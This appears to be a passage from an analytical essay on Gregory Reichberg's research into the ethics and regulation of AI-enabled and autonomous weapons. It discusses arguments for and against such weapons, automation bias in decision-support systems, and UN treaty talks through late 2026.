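Critics do not appear to have objected publicly to Reichberg's defence funding and partners. The ministry paid for only a small part of this work, since the Research Council funded the two longest projects, Warring with Machines and the one he leads now. But the source of the money may affect which questions researchers ask. DigiComp assumed that Norway would use military AI and examined how to prepare people for it. Contributors to the Research Council project had more freedom to ask whether some of these weapons are acceptable at all. Part of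 the difference is that a ministry commissions a report to use it, but a study of digital competence is of little help in deciding whether Norway should forgo a certain weapon.

### Two papers on strategy

Reichberg also studied competition between states. In *Dual-Use AI Technology in China, the US and the EU* (2022), Carrozza, Marsh and Reichberg examined AI with both civilian and military uses. They concluded that no single power will dominate the technology unchallenged, so countries face strategic choices about its risks as well as its opportunities.

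Reichberg and five co-authors published a second PRIO Paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, in January 2024. It covers the use of AI in intelligence gathering, command and control, and the operation of weapons. Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024) argue that using AI ethically gives a country a military advantage, because it helps with alliances, makes the use of AI more sustainable and improves cooperation with private companies.

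This is useful to tell generals, and it may often be true. An ally, for instance, is more likely to share data with a force it trusts. But it is a weak basis for ethics, because a commander who follows the rules to gain an advantage has no reason to follow them once the advantage is gone. Reichberg's own work on just war gives a better reason. Soldiers must spare civilians even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and an AI system that makes this harder is objectionable whether or not it helps them win.

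### Managing the risks of AI weapons

Reichberg's current project, which he leads with the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, runs from January 2025 to June 2028. Davidovic had spoken at the McCain Conference and written for the 2023 collection on the purpose of human control over AI-enabled weapons. PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* describes a study of the entire targeting process and the full life of each AI tool used in it, from development and testing to purchase and use in the field. The researchers plan to develop risk-assessment methods for manufacturers, procurement officials, investors and users, and to help policymakers make the systems easier to audit.

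The project focuses less on character than Warring with Machines did. If engineers train a target-recognition program on poor data, even a prudent, well-trained officer who later relies on it may have no way of knowing that it is unreliable. Whoever tests or buys the program has to catch the risk earlier. Hovd's work on institutions had a similar emphasis, though nothing shows that it prompted the change.

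The same problem affects the law. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether a new weapon would break international law. Reichberg moderated a discussion of this duty at PRIO's AI Days in October 2023. When announcing the panel, PRIO explained that developers constantly update the software in machine-learning systems, so it is hard to say when a review is finished. Reviewing a weapon throughout its life would at least address this, but it would cost more, and someone would have to decide which updates require a new check.

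Reichberg also attended the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in The Hague in February 2023, where government representatives agreed on a joint call to action. On 27 and 28 March 2025, he and Davidovic attended a conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics, organized by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The conference was separate from the treaty talks on autonomous weapons. PRIO concluded from it, among other things, that "responsible AI" still lacks a clear definition and that experts wanted to move from broad discussion to specific policies.

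### Satellites for Peace

On the same trip, Reichberg and his PRIO colleague Ilaria Carrozza met staff of the UN Satellite Centre to discuss how satellite images could help in disasters and conflicts. The centre later became a partner in "Satellites for Peace", a conference at PASS that Reichberg chaired with the academy's president, Sister Helen Alford. PRIO dates the conference to July 2026, but UN-SPIDER's *Satellites for Peace* gives 23–25 June, which is more likely to be right because it is more exact and comes from a UN programme whose staff took part.

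The conference dealt more with access to information than with AI. The best commercial satellite images show details smaller than 50 centimetres across, but military demand dominates the market and humanitarian organisations struggle to get them. With such images, they could assess damage, monitor ceasefires and document violations of the laws of war in places too dangerous to visit. Reichberg was looking for ways to use satellites to protect people, whereas his report for the defence ministry had treated them as a threat because they can guide attacks.

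Sharing the images carries risk, since a picture that helps an aid worker find a group of refugees could also help someone attack them. The programme covered the ethics of sharing data and the need to work closely with local communities. The participants also discussed a permanent Satellites for Peace Alliance, which PRIO hopes will pool knowledge and raise funds. They did not found the alliance, but agreed to keep discussing it.

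## What does Reichberg say about AI-enabled weapons?

Reichberg discusses AI-enabled weapons mainly in three texts. Reichberg and Syse (2021) surveyed other people's arguments for and against autonomous weapon systems (AWS) in *Applying AI on the Battlefield*, their chapter for the Vatican book, and endorsed only some of those arguments. Reichberg gives his own views in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (Reichberg, 2024), an essay on *Future Peace*, Robert Latiff's book about technology and the rush to war. The essay came out in February 2024 in an issue of the journal *Existenz* dated 2022. Reichberg and Syse (2024) gave more space to software that advises soldiers in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*.

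### Tools and the people who use them

Reichberg and Syse start from the premise that AI is a tool. It helps people or robots direct weapons at targets by imitating sensation, memory and inference. They think AI lacks full agency because it is not self-aware and cannot set goals. If an AI system contributes to a wrongful killing, responsibility lies with the people who proposed, designed, operated or directed it.

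They are wary even of the word "autonomous". People tend to call a machine autonomous until they understand it, and then call it merely automated. An improvised bomb goes off when something crosses a simple threshold, and a guided missile follows more complex rules. The Israeli-made Harpy goes further, because it destroys radar installations that nobody has picked out in advance, within a given radius.

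The chapter also explains a common way of describing the human role:

- A person is *in* the loop when the machine can find a target and propose an attack, but cannot attack until someone approves.
- A person is *on* the loop when the machine will attack by itself unless someone vetoes it.
- A person is *out of* the loop when he or she only activates the machine, which then carries out its task without reporting back.

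These are modes of operation, and one machine might run in all three. This complicates arms control, because an inspector who examines a drone may not be able to tell which mode its owner will use in a war.

The premise about responsibility is sound, but it does not settle who is to blame when many engineers wrote the software and none of them understands all of it. Commanders may also welcome the confusion. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) calls this a "moral car wash". When enough computation and procedure separate leaders from the killing, they can regard it as technically authorised and stop thinking of it as their own act.

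### The case for autonomous weapons

Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Remotely piloted drones need many operators, depend on radio links that an enemy can jam, and react only as fast as the people flying them. AWS avoid these problems and, like other drones, keep soldiers out of danger.

The moral case for AI-enabled weapons, which Reichberg and Syse take mainly from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is that machines don't feel the fear, rage and hatred that lie behind many atrocities. A robot could also accept risks that soldiers avoid, such as getting closer to a target to spare nearby civilians, or aiming at an enemy's feet instead of the chest. The philosopher B. J. Strawser concludes that if such weapons would greatly reduce suffering, armed forces may have a duty to develop them.

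All this assumes that engineers can get a machine to act well in situations they did not foresee. They can write moral rules into the software, but rules conflict, and a program must also recognise which facts matter. A robot with orders to prevent harm might attack a surgeon who is holding a knife over a wounded soldier. Reichberg and Syse also describe a Soviet colonel whose computer reported an American missile attack with the highest confidence. He suspected a fault and waited, and the computer had in fact mistaken light reflecting off clouds for a missile. The alternative to written rules is to let a machine learn good conduct from experience, roughly as children do, but in 2021 Reichberg and Syse thought this was a long way off.

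### Four objections of principle

The objection from prudence draws on Reichberg's work on Aquinas. No amount of knowledge can settle what to do in battle, because conditions keep changing and the enemy has free will. Prudent soldiers cope because they want the right things, which directs their attention to what matters morally. Someone who does not want to hurt a particular person is more likely to notice that the person is a civilian. A machine has no will, so it can never have prudence or be a trustworthy substitute for a soldier.

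Reichberg and Syse contrast this with the hope, which they associate with Socrates, that enough knowledge would make action unfailingly right. They give no other reply, and they state the objection's conclusion so firmly that it is probably their own view. But the objection compares machines with prudent soldiers, and many soldiers are not prudent. If a machine killed fewer civilians than a unit of frightened twenty-year-olds, its lack of good desires would be a weak reason to send the unit instead. The objection is stronger for searching a town than for shooting down missiles.

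Another objection is that emotion often improves judgment. Soldiers moved by mercy have refused wrongful orders and helped enemies who were no threat. A machine without emotions would have no basis for such exceptions, and if hackers reprogrammed it to commit atrocities, nothing inside it would resist. Reichberg and Syse record the Stoic reply that reason does better alone and that a machine without feelings will keep to its ethical rules. Both sides can cite real cases, since soldiers have killed prisoners out of rage and spared others out of pity. The hacking worry is harder to answer because it applies even to a machine whose original rules were excellent.

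The objection from dignity is that a human being should not die by a machine's decision. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn compared a military robot to a high-tech mousetrap. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that even killing in war can respect the enemy as a person, because soldiers attack each other for a reason that both understand. Reichberg and Syse reply that this view of war comes from an age of chivalry, and that many armies now see their enemies as criminals or terrorists. The same reasoning would also condemn high-altitude bombing and roadside bombs, which few people want to ban just for being impersonal.

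Johnson and Axinn allow defensive machines, such as a gun turret that fires on anyone who enters a forbidden zone, provided the owner has given clear warning, because anyone who enters is then presumably hostile. Reichberg and Syse argue that if a warning is enough, a publicly known war is also a warning. Combatants know that they are legitimate targets once they step onto the battlefield, so by the same reasoning a machine could kill any of them.

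Johnson and Axinn could answer that a trespasser can turn back, whereas a conscript cannot leave the war. But that is equally true of a conscript when human gunners shell him. They could also point out that soldiers who surrender are still on the battlefield but may no longer be attacked. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons, but it is a problem of discrimination, of telling legitimate targets from others, and a machine that reliably recognised surrender would solve it. Reichberg and Syse therefore seem right that the exception for defensive machines undermines the argument from dignity.

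The last objection concerns equal risk. On one account of the moral equality of combatants, soldiers may kill each other because each is defending himself against the other. An army that sends only machines runs no risk, so it loses this justification. Arkin answers that robots could eventually fight only robots. Reichberg and Syse doubt this would prevent bloodshed, because the war would move on to people unless both sides agreed to treat the loss of a robot army as final. They also cite James Cook, who warns against romanticising risk when technology can protect soldiers.

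Those who reject the moral equality of combatants have a simpler reply to the objection from equal risk. They hold that only the side with the just cause has a right to kill, so it may do so without risk to itself, as long as its machines spare civilians. Reichberg thinks that rejecting moral equality is closer to the classical view. If he rejects it too, he cannot make much use of the objection.

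Reichberg and Syse reach no verdict on the practical arguments in the chapter. Optimists expect precision and fewer deaths, while pessimists expect hacking, opaque software and an arms race in which the least scrupulous do best. The pessimists also doubt that machines can identify fighters who dress as civilians. Reichberg and Syse think the balance depends on technology that did not yet exist when they wrote.

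### Decision support and deskilling

Reichberg is at least as concerned about decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend targets while a human makes the decision. In *Existenz*, he noted that these systems were already widely used and argued that they could lead to disaster when people must decide under severe time pressure. An officer with a minute to approve a strike may know little about the target except what the software shows.

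Reichberg and Syse list several ways this can go wrong. A program may overfit, meaning that it learns its training data too closely and does badly on anything new. It may also misclassify people or objects, or give its users more information than they can absorb. The users themselves can err through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, and automation complacency, the failure to keep checking a machine that usually works.

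So a human in the loop may provide little protection. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that human oversight of AI targeting is often only nominal, because automation bias, opaque systems and institutional incentives weaken it. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), adds peer pressure to these causes. But software that quickly identifies weapons or vehicles in a camera feed might prevent mistakes and save civilians, and military ethicists disagree about whether the net effect is good, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices*.

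Reichberg and Syse distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse. To prevent accidents, they recommend rigorous testing from the design stage onwards and changes based on what users report during training. Testing does much less to prevent misuse, since a reliable system also works well for a commander with bad aims.

At the end of the 2021 chapter, Reichberg and Syse argue that soldiers still need courage and prudence, and that AI puts both under pressure. They reject Marcus Schulzke's suggestion that automation would make virtue less central to armed forces because machines can follow rules but cannot have virtues. Officers who leave judgment to software risk losing that skill.

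They present deskilling as a question for research and offer no measurements of it. But if it happens, it undermines the usual safeguard of keeping a person in the loop, because supervisors get less practice as the software improves and become less likely to catch its rare mistakes. The safeguard helps only if armed forces also give that person time to think and regular practice at deciding without the machine.

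### What has changed since 2021

Some of the technical assumptions in these texts are now out of date. In 2021 Reichberg and Syse expected machine intelligence to remain "highly selective" for the foreseeable future, meaning good at some tasks and useless at others. According to Küsters and Conradie, armed forces have since built large language models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, into their work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Reichberg and Syse had also asked whether an AI system with strong language skills could be a trustworthy partner in dialogue. Staff officers now face that question in practice, though it was fairly speculative at the time.

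The pessimists in the chapter predicted that soldiers would avoid using unreliable AI because they would not trust it. Automation bias raises nearly the opposite concern, that people trust such systems too readily.

In the *Existenz* essay, Reichberg wrote that systems based on deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, were mostly still under development. By August 2026 there were reports of fully autonomous and AI-guided drones in battle, though UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapons controls* described the reports as unconfirmed. The objection from prudence is the least outdated, because it depends on machines having no will, however capable they become.

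None of the three texts discusses loss of control over advanced AI outside weapons. Reichberg and Syse mention general AI only to say that nobody has achieved it. Their premise that AI is a tool does not rule out loss of control, since a system might act against its makers' intentions without self-awareness or anything else they would call agency.

### Regulation instead of a ban

Reichberg concludes in *Existenz* that states are very unlikely to give up weapons that matter more and more to their military planning, and he calls efforts to ban AWS "increasingly quixotic". This judgment is more about politics than ethics, and it is consistent with his earlier opposition, in the Vatican book, to deploying unsupervised lethal AWS. A person can believe that states should not use a weapon and also that they will not sign a treaty against it.

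He favors regulation instead, starting with safety, because every government wants to avoid accidentally killing its own people or starting a war. He cites the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. He thought Russia was unlikely to join such talks, but that China had shown interest and that India, Israel and Turkey were worth talking to. He also cites a proposal by Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic for states to publish their standards for testing AI weapons, so that rivals can see they would lose nothing by being equally careful.

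Reichberg thinks Latiff is too critical of military AI as a whole. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends against missiles, relies mainly on an older kind of AI that engineers understand well and have tested for years. Reichberg's concern is deep learning in systems that recognise and attack targets. He asks Latiff whether making these systems safe is hopeless, in which case it would be best to ban machine learning from targeting altogether. He never answers the question himself, though his case for regulation depends on the answer being no.

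He adds that states would ideally agree to keep computers out of command functions where an error would be intolerable, such as the control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet colonel's false alarm is a good argument for this.

Regulation has some of the same difficulties as a ban. The head of a Norwegian defence company told Reichberg that testing an advanced military system can take eight years or more, and Reichberg acknowledges that governments in an arms race may cut this testing short. A state would also find it hard to verify that its rivals had done the tests they claimed.

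### Does AI make war more likely?

Latiff believes that AI will lead to more wars, because leaders will be more willing to fight if their own soldiers are safe, and because systems that nobody fully understands may start a war by mistake. Reichberg finds both arguments plausible but wants evidence for them.

Reichberg cites Stephanie Carvin, who sees pursuing risk-free war as largely an American habit that grew out of overconfidence after the First Gulf War. If so, the same weapons might not make Norway or Japan more warlike. He also cites Nathan Leys, who suggests that autonomous weapons could help leaders back out of a crisis. A government can treat an incursion by a machine as a malfunction: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb". The loss of a drone also creates less pressure to retaliate than the death of a pilot. But the excuse works only if the other side believes it,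 and a government that could blame its machines might take more chances with them.

Reichberg does not think Leys settles the matter, and he adds another reason for concern. A state that expects AI to give its rival a decisive advantage may attack before that happens, out of the same kind of fear Sparta had of Athens. He would call such an attack unjust, but that may not stop a frightened government. He concludes that both sides need more research before claiming to know the answer.

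### The case for a treaty

Many supporters of a treaty now ask for less than the ban Reichberg dismissed. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapon systems that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for all others.

The ICRC argues that users of autonomous weapon systems often will not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It says that existing law restricts such weapons but leaves gaps, and that clear rules would also spare developers costly redesigns. The ICRC answers claims of greater precision by saying that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a good reason to distrust those claims, though it does not show what would happen if commanders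 determined to protect civilians used the same technology.

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Spoljaric jointly appealed to states to start negotiations. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans. They also argued that the gap between technology and law had widened since their appeal three years earlier, and that responsibility for unlawful attacks would become harder to establish.

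Reichberg could accept much of the ICRC's position. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons fits his concern about untested deep learning. The prohibition on targeting people would be harder for him to accept, because it rests partly on the intuition about dignity that he and Syse questioned, and because it would require states to give up something they value. The ICRC's best precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons had spread. But armies could do without blinding lasers far more easily than without AI, and the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

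In *Existenz*, Reichberg wrote that the talks on AWS under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had "largely broken down". The National's *UN talks fail to reach agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported that the convention's 2021 review conference had ended with an agreement only to keep talking. The talks then recovered for a time. In 2023 states told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

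The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, and that they chose "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate". In a critical account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports binding rules, adds that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed from the text in the final hours. The states left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and any of them can block it because they decide by consensus. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

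Reichberg was right to expect little from Russia, but the United States also worked to weaken the text. He had called for new forums, and Løvold now concludes that states serious about rules must pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons, but it could still influence them. The new mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so it still leaves out decision-support systems, an omission that Reichberg had said made the Geneva talks too narrow.
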